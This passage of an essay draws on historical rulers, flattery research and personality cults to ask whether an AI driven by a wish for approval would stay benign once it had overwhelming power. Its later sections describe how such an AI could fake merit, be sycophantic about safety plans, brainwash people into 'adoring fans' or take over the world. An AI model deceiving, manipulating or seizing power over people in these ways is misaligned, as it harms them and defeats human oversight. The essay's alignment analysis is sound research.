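Leopold II's reign comes close to being an experiment on how checks on power affect a ruler, because he ruled two countries at the same time. He was king of the Belgians from 1865 until his death in 1909, and from 1885 to 1908 he also personally owned the Congo Free State, a huge territory in central Africa. In *Leopold II and the Selectorate*, Bueno de Mesquita (2007) uses Leopold's reign to test a theory of government that he developed with Alastair Smith and two other political scientists.

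The theory assumes that every leader wants first to stay in power and second to control as much money as possible. A leader's behaviour then depends on two groups. The selectorate is everyone who has some say in choosing the leader and some chance of sharing the privileges he hands out. The winning coalition is the part of the selectorate whose support he needs to stay in power.

Suppose a ruler has 50 million francs, which he can either divide among his essential supporters or spend on draining the country's swamps, a project worth 30 francs to each inhabitant. If he needs 1,000 supporters, each would get 50,000 francs and would prefer the money. If he needs 5 million, each would get only 10 francs and would prefer the drainage. A completely selfish ruler would therefore bribe his supporters in the first case and improve public health in the second. The numbers are invented, but the reasoning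 is Bueno de Mesquita's. A ruler who needs only a few people out of many can also replace any of them easily, so he can keep them loyal for less than the whole budget and keep the rest for himself.

In Belgium, Leopold needed the cooperation of an elected parliament. Early in his reign, only about 137,000 of nearly six million Belgians could vote, but the country was still unusually democratic for its time. Belgian workers gained the right to strike in 1873. In 1886 Leopold supported a large programme of road and railway building to reduce unemployment, and in 1889 he supported a law banning employers from hiring children under twelve.

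Leopold never went to the Congo, and there he needed only the armed men who worked for him. His police force, the Force Publique, received low wages and large commissions on the rubber it collected. Its men beat, maimed and killed villagers who did not meet their quotas. They cut off hands to prove they had killed rebels, and because they were rewarded for the hands, they began mutilating people indiscriminately. Bueno de Mesquita cites estimates of as many as ten million dead, though any total is uncertain because nobody had counted the population beforehand.

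Leopold ruled Belgium and the Congo at the same time, so if ruthlessness alone explained his conduct, or if power had changed his whole character, Belgians should have suffered too. Fear also fits badly as an explanation, since the Congolese could not reach him in Brussels. Fear did affect people lower in the hierarchy. One soldier told a missionary that he and his comrades would die if they failed to bring in the rubber.

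The release explanation fits much better. Bueno de Mesquita concludes that Leopold's rule in the Congo reflected his real character more closely than his rule in Belgium did, because he inherited the Belgian system but could choose any system he liked in the Congo. However, a narrower kind of corruption would also fit. If people feel distant from those they don't depend on, as Magee and Smith propose, Leopold could have lost whatever concern he had for the Congolese while keeping some for the Belgians. The case is good evidence that checks on his power changed what he did, but it doesn't show whether they restrained cruelty he already had or helped prevent it from developing.

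### Were the Congolese simply too foreign?

Belgium and the Congo differed in more than the checks on Leopold's power. The Congolese were thousands of miles away, and many Europeans despised them as barely human, an attitude that makes cruelty easier. Leopold might have treated them badly even if he had needed some of their votes.

Bueno de Mesquita tries to rule out racial contempt as the explanation for Leopold's brutality in the Congo by pointing to Mobutu Sese Seko, who ruled the same country, later called Zaire, from 1965 to 1997. Mobutu was African and belonged to the same ethnic group as many of his subjects, yet he ended competitive elections, stole vast sums of foreign aid, and was responsible for an estimated several hundred thousand deaths. His case shows that a ruler can plunder and kill without racial contempt, but contempt may still have influenced Leopold, whose rule may have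 killed many times more people. Mobutu was also a different man, and he inherited a country that colonial rule had damaged.

The Congo's transfer from Leopold to the Belgian state is a better comparison, because the victims stayed the same while the checks on their rulers changed. The journalist Edmund Morel noticed that ships brought riches from the Congo to Belgium and took back almost nothing but weapons, and he concluded that the rubber must come from forced labour. Public outrage eventually made Leopold give up the colony to the Belgian state in 1908. Belgian rule was still harsh but, according to Bueno de Mesquita, significantly better than Leopold's. The Congolese were as foreign to Belgian ministers as they had been to Leopold, so contempt alone cannot explain the change. The publicity that forced the transfer may have mattered as much as the new form of government.

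Like a Congolese child, a ten-year-old in a Belgian coal mine could not vote or punish the king. But the Belgian child had parents, priests and newspapers to speak up for him, and the king needed the support of some of the people who listened. As with parents and infants, the weak were safer because other people with some power cared about them.

### Rulers who stayed moderate

The optimist in Byrnes's *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* cites Lee Kuan Yew, prime minister of Singapore from 1959 to 1990, as evidence that unchecked power does not always lead to cruelty. The optimist says that Lee had a great deal of power for 30 years and stayed "pretty sane and humble", but grants that this power was not absolute. Bueno de Mesquita names both Lee and the Chinese leader Deng Xiaoping as rare autocrats who cared about the public good.

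In Singapore, Lee Kuan Yew faced fewer checks than most elected leaders. His party won every seat in parliament at four general elections in a row, from 1968 to 1980. His government could imprison people without trial, and it held Chia Thye Poh, a former opposition member of parliament, for 23 years.

But Lee depended heavily on others. Singapore had few natural resources, bought much of its water from Malaysia and relied on foreign companies for jobs and exports. Investors could leave if he stole from them or if the courts became too corrupt to enforce contracts. He still had to win elections, and until 1989 a court in London could hear appeals against most Singapore court decisions. In Bueno de Mesquita's terms, Lee may have had to satisfy so many people that even a selfish man in his place would have governed well.

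Deng had fewer outside checks, and he is a much weaker example of kindness. A ruler can want his country to prosper and still care little about the people who oppose him. In 1989 Deng approved the use of troops against protesters in Beijing, and the soldiers killed at least hundreds of people.

Economic growth is generally a poor sign of a ruler's kindness. Millemaci (2025), in *Have Autocrats Governed for the Long Term*, examined how far rulers act for their people's long-term benefit and found that democracies are at least as likely as autocracies to reach any given level of such benevolence. Growth rates vary more among autocracies than among democracies, and some autocracies grow very fast, but wider measures of development do not show this pattern. Millemaci concludes that fast growth under autocrats probably comes from the regime's self-interest. This conclusion infers motives from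 national outcomes, which cannot show what a ruler felt.

Some hereditary kings are more promising cases. Charles III of Spain, who reigned from 1759 to 1788, had no strong parliament to restrain him, and the biologist Frederick Adams Woods described him as "enlightened, efficient, just, and sincere". But in 1766 rioters in Madrid frightened him into leaving the city and dismissing an unpopular minister, so he had good reason afterwards to care what ordinary people thought.

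Hillis's *The Honest Authoritarian* compares Lee with George Washington, who gave up his command after winning the war and later left the presidency after two terms. Washington never had unchecked power over his fellow citizens, and he gave up the power he had. His example suggests that leaders who dislike unchecked power tend to refuse it or resign, so the rulers who keep it for decades are not a fair sample of how people would behave with it. However, Washington did have nearly unchecked power over the people he enslaved, and he kept it until he died.

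Even a ruler who sympathises with the poor can starve them if nobody dares tell him what is happening. Bueno de Mesquita thinks Mao Zedong sincerely wanted to help the poor. But Mao's Great Leap Forward, a campaign of forced collective farming and rapid industrialisation that began in 1958, led to a famine that killed tens of millions of people. Local officials reported imaginary harvests, and in 1959 Mao purged the defence minister, who had criticised the campaign.

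### Kings were seldom safe

None of these rulers had complete immunity, and European kings had much less than their titles suggest. The criminologist Manuel Eisner studied the deaths of 1,513 monarchs in 45 European monarchies between 600 and 1800. According to the University of Cambridge, his 2011 study found that 22% died violently and 15% were murdered, with about 10 murders per 1,000 years of rule. If that rate were constant, a king who reigned for 20 years had about an 18% chance of being murdered.

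The danger to monarchs came mainly from other powerful people. The most common reason for killing a monarch was to put somebody else on the throne, followed by conflict with a neighbouring ruler and then by personal revenge. In 1308, for example, Albert I of Germany insulted his nephew at a banquet, and the nephew and his companions killed him on the ride home. Killings by outsiders, such as angry subjects, were the least common. So a medieval king might do as he liked to his peasants but still have to be careful with his relatives and generals.

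These figures make fear a plausible explanation for much royal cruelty, but they do not prove it, because cruelty may also have given people more reason to kill kings. The murder of monarchs became much rarer after the sixteenth century, so if fear was the main cause of cruelty, later kings should have been gentler. However, laws and parliaments also changed over that period, and either could have restrained a king who felt safe.

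Bueno de Mesquita notes that modern autocrats are more likely than democratic leaders to lose power in their first couple of years, and less likely afterwards. He thinks many govern fairly well at first, while they are insecure, and show "their true colors" once they are safe. If fear made rulers govern badly, they would govern worst at first, so his account instead supports the view that rulers behave worse when released from constraints.

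However, a ruler may feel less safe than he is. The economist Ronald Wintrobe argued that the more people fear a ruler, the less he can trust them when they say they are loyal, a problem he called the dictator's dilemma. By the mid-1930s Stalin had defeated every organised rival in the Soviet Communist Party, yet in 1937 and 1938 his secret police shot nearly 700,000 people. His power to punish disloyalty may have left him unable to believe that anyone was loyal.

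### Able kings and strong parliaments

If the release account is right, removing the checks on rulers should make their personal qualities matter more. *History's Masters* (Ottinger and Voigtländer, 2025) tested this for intelligence, using Woods's early twentieth-century assessments of 339 monarchs in 13 European states between about 1000 and 1800. Woods rated 123 of them as capable, 128 as incapable and 88 as neither.

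Historians may call a king capable just because his country did well, so their ratings alone cannot show that able kings caused success. Ottinger and Voigtländer used inbreeding to address this problem. Royal families often married relatives, which lowered their children's average ability, but nobody at the time understood this. Charles II of Spain was the son of an uncle and niece, and earlier marriages between relatives had made him about as inbred as a child of siblings. He did not talk until he was four or walk until he was eight. Since heirs took the throne whether or not they were able, inbreeding produced differences in ability that had little to do with how well the country was already doing.

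The table shows the estimated effect of one standard deviation more ability, which is nearly one step on Woods's three-step scale.

| | Change in territory during the reign | Change in urban population |
|---|---|---|
| Ruler with few limits on his authority | +14% | +16% |
| Ruler with substantial limits | −4% (could be chance) | −7% (could be chance) |

In England, the king's ability was linked to the state's success before 1600 but not afterwards, when Parliament became much stronger. Checks on royal power seem to have protected countries from bad kings but also reduced the benefits of good ones.

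In a 2005 study, Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken looked at 57 leaders who had died in office of natural causes or in accidents since the Second World War. Because such deaths come at more or less random times, a consistent change in economic growth afterwards suggests that the leader mattered. Growth changed after the deaths of autocrats but not noticeably after the deaths of democratic leaders. The method shows that individual autocrats affected growth, but not whether they were mostly good or bad for it.

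Both studies measure competence or its results, not kindness. Ottinger and Voigtländer quote Woods as saying that he left moral traits out of his ratings of intellect as far as possible. He called Maria Theresa of Austria "able and very industrious", but in December 1744 she ordered all Jews to leave Prague. Gaining territory isn't evidence of kindness either, particularly toward the people who lived there. If the same pattern holds for kindness, an unchecked ruler's treatment of his subjects would depend heavily on his character, but nobody has shown this with comparable data.

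Rulers can govern badly without having been ruthless in winning power. An eldest son does not have to be ruthless to inherit a throne, so if selection fully explained bad rule, hereditary kings should have been about as decent as other people. Yet Acton's list of wicked rulers includes Philip II of Spain and Louis XIV of France, who both inherited their crowns, and Leopold inherited his. Selection for ruthlessness could still make bad rule more common, and heirs are not ordinary people either, since they grow up expecting others to obey them.

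### Do rulers get worse with time?

If power corrupts, rulers should get worse the longer they hold it. Papaioannou and van Zanden (2012), in *The Dictator Effect*, looked for such a decline in 58 countries in Africa and the Near East between 1960 and 2009. They estimated that each additional year under the same leader reduced annual economic growth by 0.13 percentage points. After 20 years, annual growth would be about 2.6 points lower, a larger figure than these countries' average growth in income per person, which was about 1.6% a year. Long rule was also associated with higher inflation and less democratic institutions. The effect on growth was concentrated in young states and was not clear in older ones.

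This kind of decline can happen without any change in a ruler's character. Papaioannou and van Zanden suggest that an ageing dictator has less reason to protect an economy he will not be taxing for much longer. They also describe how a dictator may lose touch with reality. He often begins as the leader of a team, gradually gets rid of its more independent members, and comes to rely on relatives and people who tell him what he wants to hear. He can then make worse decisions even if his goals have not changed.

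*The dictator effect* (Papaioannou and van Zanden, 2014), the version published two years later, adds another possible cause, the "winner effect", in which success itself changes a dictator's personality. But Papaioannou and van Zanden measure growth, inflation and the quality of institutions, which cannot distinguish a ruler who has become selfish from one who has become badly informed. Release from constraint could also explain the decline, because a ruler who has removed his opponents has fewer reasons to behave well than he had in his first year.

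The best way to tell corruption from release would be to follow dictators who later came under checks again. Mathieu Kérékou took power in Benin in a 1972 coup and ruled as a dictator until popular protest forced him to accept reforms. He lost a free election in 1991 and left office. He won the 1996 election, governed under the new constitution and stepped down in 2006, when it barred him from running again. He could still accept limits after nearly two decades of dictatorship, which fits release. But one case proves little, and he may have accepted them only because he had no realistic alternative.

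### Hubris syndrome

In a 2009 paper in the journal *Brain*, David Owen, a physician and former British foreign secretary, and the psychiatrist Jonathan Davidson proposed that power can cause a personality disorder, which they called hubris syndrome. They listed 14 symptoms, including excessive self-confidence, contempt for advice and recklessness, and required at least three for a diagnosis. They reviewed a century of American presidents and British prime ministers and judged that George W. Bush, David Lloyd George, Neville Chamberlain, Margaret Thatcher and Tony Blair had the syndrome.

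The evidence for hubris syndrome is weak. Owen and Davidson relied on biographies and other public records and did not examine the leaders. They knew how each leader's career had turned out, so a failed war or policy could easily have made earlier confidence look like a symptom. They also had no comparison group of equally ambitious people who never gained power. Seven of the syndrome's 14 symptoms also belong to narcissistic personality disorder, and doctors have not adopted hubris syndrome as a standard diagnosis.

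Owen and Davidson said that hubris syndrome usually fades after a leader loses power. They took this as evidence that power causes the syndrome, but the symptoms would also fade if power only let leaders act on traits they already had. A confident person who no longer has officials to overrule or armies to send abroad will show fewer symptoms, whether or not her personality has changed.

One symptom bears on the approval drive. Leaders with the syndrome supposedly think that they answer to history or God rather than to their colleagues, and that this higher judge will vindicate them. Such a leader still wants approval, but from an imagined judge who always takes her side. If that is common, it weakens the idea that imagined disapproval would restrain a powerful agent.

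### From rulers to an agent with no rivals

No ruler has had overwhelming power. Even Leopold needed armed men in the Congo and buyers for his rubber, and he lost the colony when the public turned against him. Applying the record of rulers to an agent that needs nobody therefore means extrapolating far beyond known cases.

Some causes of bad rule would not apply to an agent with overwhelming power. If it needed no supporters, it would not have to rob anyone to pay them, as a dictator with 1,000 cronies to keep happy might. If nobody could overthrow it, it would also have no reason to terrorise people, and if it could tell what they really thought, it would escape the dictator's dilemma. It might therefore treat people better than a frightened dictator would.

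Leopold is the main reason to doubt this. He was in no danger from the Congolese and took far more than he needed to pay his agents. The helplessness of the Congolese evidently did not make him kinder, at least towards people he never had to see, although an experiment that Hoeft and Mill cite suggests it might have. In that experiment, people treated completely powerless partners better than slightly weaker ones.

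There is better evidence that checks affect how rulers behave than that power changes their characters, so an agent's initial motives would matter a great deal. But the record contains little evidence about how long good motives last without checks, because nearly all the rulers people cite as moderate faced some checks.

Leopold probably had the ordinary wish for approval. He presented his Congo venture as a humanitarian project, and he had its records burned before Belgium took over in 1908. Concern for his reputation gave him a reason to hide the killing, but for more than twenty years it was not enough to make him stop it. An agent that wants approval and is much better able to hide its actions could respond to criticism in the same way.

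## What a wish for approval does when approval can be commanded

Leopold kept much of Europe's good opinion for years while his agents were killing people, because few Europeans knew about the killings. The approval drive rewards a person for perceiving that others think well of him, whether or not he deserves it. A host whose guests praise a shop-bought pie, thinking he baked it, may enjoy the compliment almost as much as if he had.

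In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions*, Byrnes imagines someone who secretly presses a reward button whenever he notices his robot following rules. He argues that the robot would come to want people to notice it following the rules, rather than value the rules themselves. It would deceive people when that worked better. Humans usually take some pride in the rules as well, but they still want to look good.

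### Five routes to approval

An agent that wants approval can get it in at least five ways:

- Deserve it.
- Fake the merit.
- Coerce praise.
- Choose an admiring audience.
- Alter the audience's minds.

Suppose an official wants a town's residents to admire her for their clean drinking water. She can clean the water, forge the test results, jail anyone who complains, spend all her time with her supporters, or change people's minds so that they adore her even if the water is dirty.

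The table gives invented scores, in points, for three officials with different amounts of power. Each score is the effort involved plus the expected loss from exposure or resistance. For example, forging the results takes a mayor 10 points of effort. If she has a 50% chance of being exposed by a newspaper and would lose 200 points if exposed, her total is 10 + 0.5 × 200 = 110. A dictator who censors the newspapers might have a 20% chance of exposure and lose only 50 points if exposed, so his total is 10 + 0.2 × 50 = 20.

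| Route | Mayor | Dictator | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deserve it | 60 | 40 | 10 |
| Fake the merit | 110 | 20 | 2 |
| Coerce praise | 300 | 15 | 2 |
| Choose an admiring audience | 70 | 10 | 1 |
| Alter the audience's minds | Impossible | 200 | 3 |

Cleaning the water is the cheapest option for the mayor, the second most expensive for the dictator, and the most expensive for the superintelligence, even though the superintelligence can do it for a sixth of what the mayor pays.

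Other numbers would give a different order, but there is reason to expect this general pattern. Deserving admiration mostly takes work, such as laying pipes and changing filters, while the main obstacle to the other routes is resistance from people, who investigate, refuse to cooperate, leave or argue back. Emerson defined power as the ability to overcome resistance, so more power most directly makes those other routes easier. An agent that was very skilled but had little power over people might still find it easiest to deserve their admiration.

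A machine might also learn to fake merit before it had much power. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes imagines a machine whose programmers make it want the approval of a man called Hugh. Some of what it does to please Hugh will be honest and some will not, but all of it ends with Hugh expressing approval, so the machine learns to pursue expressions of approval. Byrnes expects it to learn to seem honest before it learns to be honest, because Hugh's immediate reaction depends on how the machine comes across.

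A reader commenting on *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions* suggests that two limits keep humans from cheating to satisfy their wish for approval. Other people are hard to fool, so someone who pretends to be a billionaire is usually found out, and people cannot edit their own minds. A superintelligence might escape both limits. If it edited itself to feel admired all the time, it would not need to deceive or brainwash anyone, but it would also have no reason to care what people thought of it.

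### Praise on command

Dictators have often coerced praise. The historian Frank Dikötter studied eight of them, including Mussolini, Hitler, Stalin and Mao, for a book on personality cults, the organised public worship of a leader. In HKU Bulletin's *Cults of Fear* (2019), he describes brownshirts who handed out posters of Hitler, told people where to hang them, and came back to check that they had. By 1939, workers at the Stalin Factory on Stalin Square in the city of Stalinsk might meet in the Stalin House of Culture to write a letter to Stalin. When Mao died, some people cried in public and then opened their best bottle of wine at home.

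The economist Timur Kuran calls this kind of pretence preference falsification. Sunstein (2025) explains in *Preference Falsification* that it helps account for why revolutions surprise people, since few can tell how many others are also hiding their opinions.

Researchers can estimate how common it is for people to feign approval of a ruler. *Authoritarian Rallying as Reputational Cascade* examines the jump in Vladimir Putin's popularity after Russia annexed Crimea in 2014. It combines repeated interviews with a list experiment, in which people say how many statements on a list they agree with but not which ones. Comparing answers to lists with and without a sensitive statement shows how many people privately agree with it. About three-quarters of those who rallied to Putin were hiding their real opinions to some degree.

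Forced praise can be useful to a dictator who doesn't enjoy it. Dikötter thinks personality cults have more to do with fear than with admiration. A dictator who seized power knows that others could do the same. If he makes his allies praise him in front of one another, they all have to lie, so none of them can tell who would join a plot.

Crabtree, Kern and Siegel (2020), in *Cults of personality, preference falsification, and the dictator's dilemma*, suggest another use for absurd praise. In their mathematical model, most people dislike giving such praise, such as calling the leader the country's greatest pharmacist, but those who are truly loyal or have no scruples about lying mind it less. A dictator can therefore learn something about his subordinates from how eagerly they join in, and can give them suitable jobs. For example, an official who joins in eagerly may also be willing to run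 a prison camp.

Such a test stops working once everyone performs the old acts of worship, so the dictator has to demand more extreme ones. The blog that published *Unscrupulous Flattery* (2020), a commentary on the model, also summarises historian Malte Rolf's account of how this happened in the Soviet Union. If a local committee planned a bust of Lenin, the committee above it needed a bigger one.

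According to the commentary, Stalin probably did not need a cult to find ruthless subordinates, because the leading Bolsheviks had already shown how ruthless they were willing to be. The commentary also notes that the model assumes the dictator gets no pleasure from the praise. If he did, he would find it harder to tell loyal followers from opportunists.

Personality cults are therefore good evidence that powerful people can easily obtain praise, but weak evidence that they seek it because they want approval. In a comment on his *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions*, Byrnes attributes the pursuit of prestige mainly to the approval drive and the pursuit of dominance mainly to a different drive. A dictator who builds a cult out of fear or a love of dominance may have little approval drive.

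### Flattery nobody ordered

People in power also receive insincere praise without asking for it. Park, Westphal and Stern (2011), in *Set up for a Fall*, surveyed 451 chief executives of American companies, along with directors and senior managers who dealt with them. On average, these directors and managers reported exaggerating a compliment about the chief executive's strategic insight 3.6 times in the previous year, and expressing more agreement than they felt 3.3 times. One manager said he had praised a chief executive for leading the company through a difficult period, without mentioning that conditions had been improving across the industry.

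Park and colleagues found that chief executives with higher social status received more flattery, especially from people of lower status. The amount of flattery was almost unrelated to what the flatterers really thought of the chief executive's judgement and leadership (a correlation of −0.03). But the more flattery chief executives received, the more highly they rated their own abilities compared with how their peers rated them. That correlation was 0.24, which accounts for about 6% of the differences in overconfidence, and the link remained after the researchers controlled for each person's earlier overconfidence.

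Overconfident chief executives were also less likely to change a failing strategy. *Mirror, mirror* (Henretty, 2012) reports that much-flattered chief executives whose companies were doing badly were up to 64% more likely to lose their jobs. An agent with overwhelming power has no equivalent of a board of directors, which can dismiss a chief executive who has lost touch with what others really think of him.

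Flattery can also hide growing dislike, so a leader may receive more praise even as people come to like him less. Becker's Hospital Review's *Study* describes research on 3,895 pairs of chief executives and top managers, in which managers who ingratiated themselves with the chief executive could come to resent him and criticise him to journalists.

### Adoring fans

The pessimist in Byrnes's dialogue takes the fifth route to its extreme. He says a superintelligence that wanted human admiration, as people want prestige, would brainwash humans into "adoring fans" and then modify their brains so they could feel far more adulation than any human can now. The machine would get all the approval it could want from people who were neither lying nor afraid, but who had lost any choice in the matter.

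How far a machine would go to get people's approval depends partly on when it wants that approval. Byrnes considers a machine that single-mindedly pursues people's approval of an answer it gives, such as a plan for making later machines safe.

If a machine is asked for a safety plan and wants its readers to be pleased soon after they read it, it will at best be sycophantic, trying to please and convince them whether or not the plan is sound. Experts already disagree about which safety plans would work, so some of them must be convinced by plans that are wrong, and a persuasive machine could exploit their capacity for error.

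If a machine wants people to be pleased eventually, Byrnes expects it to try to take over the world and brainwash them. A machine that needs approval this afternoon can do little except choose its words, but with 50 years it could first gain control of people and then make them as pleased as it likes.

Eventual approval is safer only if people can still judge for themselves when the time comes, because only then will they know that a bad plan has failed. Sycophancy is a separate problem, since even users who could complain about it may not want to. Byrnes, in *Steve Byrnes's Shortform*, guesses that the average chatbot user likes quite high levels of it.

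Both predictions concern a machine that cares only about approval. Byrnes's own proposal combines the wish for approval with sympathy and pride in honesty, and his optimist denies that a machine with all three motives would pursue admiration above all else.

Another possible solution is to change how the machine uses people's opinions. In the 2010s the AI researcher Paul Christiano worked on what he called act-based approval-directed agents. *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics* describes them as machines that do only what their human supervisors would want them to do. Such a machine would not lie, because its supervisors would not want it to. It would not brainwash them either, since hardly anyone wants to be brainwashed, even if they would be delighted afterwards. The important difference is between following the judgement people have now and trying to produce a favourable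 one later. The human approval drive seems to lead to both. A woman may refuse to lie because her friends would disapprove, or lie to make them think better of her.

### Whether forced approval is worth having

In the *Phenomenology of Spirit* (1807), G. W. F. Hegel gave a reason to doubt the pessimist's assumption that approval is equally rewarding however one gets it. He described two people who each want the other to recognise him as a free being. They fight, and the one who fears death more gives in and becomes the other's slave. The master now has the slave's recognition, but it cannot give him what he fought for because he regards the slave as little more than a tool.

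If approval satisfies an agent only when others could have withheld it, a powerful agent has a selfish reason to leave others free. Someone who wants to know whether he sings well needs listeners who can walk out. He might even protect his critics, because praise means more from people who would have complained if he had sung badly.

We can use the costs in the table to estimate how strong this preference for freely given approval would need to be. Suppose freely given admiration is worth 100 points and other admiration is worth a fraction q of that.

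- The dictator gains 100 − 40 = 60 by cleaning the water and 100q − 15 by coercing praise. He does better to coerce praise only if q is above 0.75.
- The superintelligence gains 100 − 10 = 90 by cleaning the water and 100q − 3 by altering minds. It does better to alter minds only if q is above 0.93.

On these numbers, even a slight preference for free approval keeps the superintelligence from altering minds, because it can deserve admiration with so little effort. But Byrnes's pessimist also expects altered brains to feel much more admiration than ordinary ones. If they felt ten times as much, altering minds would be worth 1,000q − 3, and the superintelligence would do it whenever q was above about 0.09. So a drive for ever more adulation would be much more dangerous than one that a moderate amount could satisfy.

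A preference for freely given approval also leaves two of the routes open, because people who believe forged water tests admire the official freely, and so do supporters she has picked for their loyalty. Faking merit would give the dictator 100 − 20 = 80 points, more than he would get by cleaning the water. To rule this out, his approval drive would have to respond only to well-informed admiration. An agent that needed free admirers might also be content with a few dozen of them and enslave everyone else.

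Even sincere approval can be flawed. If a superintelligence brainwashed people into adoring it, their adoration would be sincere, so reading their minds would give the superintelligence no reason for doubt. It would reject their adoration only if its drive for approval depended on how the approval came about.

### Do powerful people discount praise?

Hegel's argument is about what recognition is, so it does not depend on whether real masters feel dissatisfied, but psychologists have tested something close to that question. In 2012 Ena Inesi, Deborah Gruenfeld and Adam Galinsky published five studies of how people with power interpret kindness. Participants with power were more likely to think that people who did them favours wanted something in return. They were also less thankful, less trusting and less keen to return the favour. In a study of married people, those who earned more than their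 spouse were more likely to see the spouse's favours as self-interested, and reported less commitment to the marriage when they did. In *The curse of celebrity status*, Henretty (2012) interviewed Galinsky about the research and connected it with celebrities' difficulty in forming close relationships.

*Poisoned Praise* (Kunstman, Fitzpatrick and Smith, 2018) tested praise, which is closer to approval than favours are. The researchers told 121 students that each would work with a partner as a boss, a subordinate or an equal. Bosses would control the rewards and evaluate their subordinates. Each student wrote a comparison of their personality to an animal's, then received warm praise from the partner, who was fictitious. Bosses were more likely than the others to attribute the praise to the partner's motives, such as wanting to be liked, and less likely to attribute it to their own qualities.

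In a second experiment with 140 students, some partners gave only neutral feedback, calling the essay "fine". Bosses discounted this more than subordinates did, just as they did with praise. Power may therefore make people dismiss others' opinions in general, even when they don't suspect flattery. But suspicion probably played some part, because bosses thought worse of their partners than subordinates did only when the partners had praised them.

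A less noticed result from the second experiment counts against relying on Hegel's argument as a safeguard. Students who received praise felt more superior than those who received neutral feedback, and this effect showed no sign of being weaker for bosses. With about 35 students in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a difference. Still, people may enjoy a compliment even while telling a researcher that it was probably insincere.

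Some evidence points to cynicism, but SPSP, a professional society of social psychologists, describes a study in which powerful people were more grateful for kindness. It suggests that their high self-esteem lets them take kindness at face value, because it reflects well on them.

Park and colleagues also found that chief executives who received more flattery tended to be more overconfident, which would be odd if powerful people simply dismissed it. The settings may explain the difference. Kunstman's bosses received one compliment from a stranger who obviously stood to gain from it. The chief executives heard praise repeatedly, and most of the people who might flatter them were outside directors and managers at other companies, whose praise looked more independent. Park and colleagues also cite research finding that people easily spot flattery aimed at others but tend to take it at face value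 when it is aimed at themselves.

Some rulers seem to have been content with praise they had good reason to distrust. *The Dictator's Dilemma* (Wintrobe, 1998) retells the historian Suetonius's story of the emperor Nero, who was proud of his lyre playing. Greek cities that held music contests began sending him every prize. Delighted, he invited the messengers to dinner and sang for them. When they applauded, he declared that only the Greeks really listened to music. Suetonius disliked Nero and wrote about 50 years after his death, so the story may be exaggerated. But Dikötter also speaks of the "sheer vanity" of twentieth-century dictators. Nicolae Ceaușescu, whose personality cult was among the most extravagant in Europe, called a rally in Bucharest in December 1989 to show that Romanians supported him. He looked astonished when the crowd began to boo, and he fled the city the next day.

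Other rulers doubted the praise they received, but this did not lead them to free anyone. Mao remained deeply suspicious of the men who promoted his cult, and Stalin had hundreds of thousands of people shot. The hopeful reading of Hegel is weak here, because a ruler who distrusts praise has as much reason to trust nobody as to make honest opinions safe. The students in the experiments became less thankful and thought worse of the people who praised them. Nobody has shown that such people give up power to find out what others really think.

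If nobody could threaten an agent, it could allow criticism without risking a coup, but it would do so only if it cared what its critics thought.

### Whose opinion counts

Hegel's master gets no satisfaction from the slave's recognition, partly because he doesn't respect the slave. He could come to respect the slave, but he could also seek the approval of other masters. A planter in the American South could care intensely about his honour among other planters and not at all about what the people he enslaved thought of him. Leopold similarly worked to impress Europeans rather than the Congolese.

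Byrnes thinks the approval drive responds most strongly to friends and people one admires. In a comment on his *Social drives 2*, he guesses that the brain places each person on a scale from enemy to friend, with strangers near the middle. Someone who makes one's life worse moves towards the enemy end. If Alice wants pizza and her sister Beth persuades their parents to order sushi, Alice may briefly see Beth as an enemy and want to annoy her rather than please her. A powerful person could therefore stop minding a critic's disapproval by coming to see the critic as an enemy.

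Ordinary people can write off those who object to their behavior only to a limited extent. If Alice quarrels with her housemate Beth, she has to make up with her because they will still be living together tomorrow. The less someone depends on others, the more easily they can dismiss anyone who objects. They will still want approval, but they will seek it from people who are increasingly likely to give it.

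Programmers might be able to prevent this in a machine by fixing whose approval it wants. Byrnes suggests using software that recognises particular people on video, so that only their reactions trigger the reward. He points out that parents have no such control over whom their teenagers admire.

Fixing whose approval counts would stop the machine from replacing its critics, but not from deceiving them or altering their minds. A machine that wanted only its makers' approval might also treat everyone else however its makers liked. Byrnes would still have the machine want real people's approval, because he thinks this desire also encourages good things such as respect for democratic fairness. He admits that it brings sycophancy and a temptation to brainwash, and he hopes to balance it against other motives.

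If programmers let the machine choose whose approval to seek, it might come to care mostly about the approval of other machines. They would understand its achievements better than people could, and it might need their cooperation long after it had stopped needing ours. It could also build machines that admired it, which would make choosing an audience almost the same as altering minds. Independent machines would be a more useful audience because they could disapprove of it and perhaps resist, but their disapproval would protect people only if they cared how it treated us.

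## Whether pride and conscience hold without an outside check

Pride in one's virtues could keep an agent from seeking approval dishonestly. Someone who is proud of being honest doesn't want admiration he can get only by lying, even if the lie is certain to work. Whether this pride would last in an agent that nobody can check depends on where it comes from and what sustains it.

### From approval to pride

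On Byrnes's account, pride grows out of approval in stages. Suppose a girl shares her sweets and her older brother is delighted, which rewards her. Byrnes argues in *Social drives 1* that thoughts alone can trigger rewards, so the next time she shares, she feels pleased just imagining what he would say. In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions*, Byrnes guesses that approval triggers such rewards thousands of times a day, including when people are alone. Eventually the girl thinks of herself as generous and enjoys living up to it.

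Her brother can see only what she does, but her brain also has access to what she intends. So a plan to look generous while hiding the best sweets can feel shameful as soon as she thinks of it. Byrnes says people mostly want to have the desires that would impress their friends if their friends could read minds. Friends can't do this, he adds, "but our own reward function can". His imaginary robot has no such inner check, because its rewards depend only on what its owner notices.

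*“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics* applies this to a man called Alex. Alex admires Hugh, and Hugh prizes honesty. Alex could eventually win Hugh's praise by tricking him into thinking Alex is honest. But Alex has to judge the plan now, and he imagines Hugh being appalled by it. This gives Alex a reason to drop the plan even if he is sure it would succeed, although Byrnes grants that other motives might outweigh it.

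### Being honest and being thought honest

Wanting to be admired is a desire for a result, while wanting to act honestly is a desire to behave in a certain way. Theriault, Young and Barrett (2021) distinguish more finely between the pursuit of reputation, a felt duty to do what others expect, and moral obligation, which comes from a value that a person has made her own and may go against those expectations.

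A nurse might report a colleague's mistake because she wants to look conscientious, because her coworkers expect it, or because she thinks patients deserve the truth. If she could control what her coworkers thought, she could make them admire her and expect nothing of her. Her only remaining reason to report the mistake would then be her belief that patients deserve the truth.

A little algebra shows what pride adds. Suppose a man would gain G points by lying on a job application and lose L points if caught, which happens with probability p. Let c be the displeasure he feels at lying, whether or not anyone finds out.

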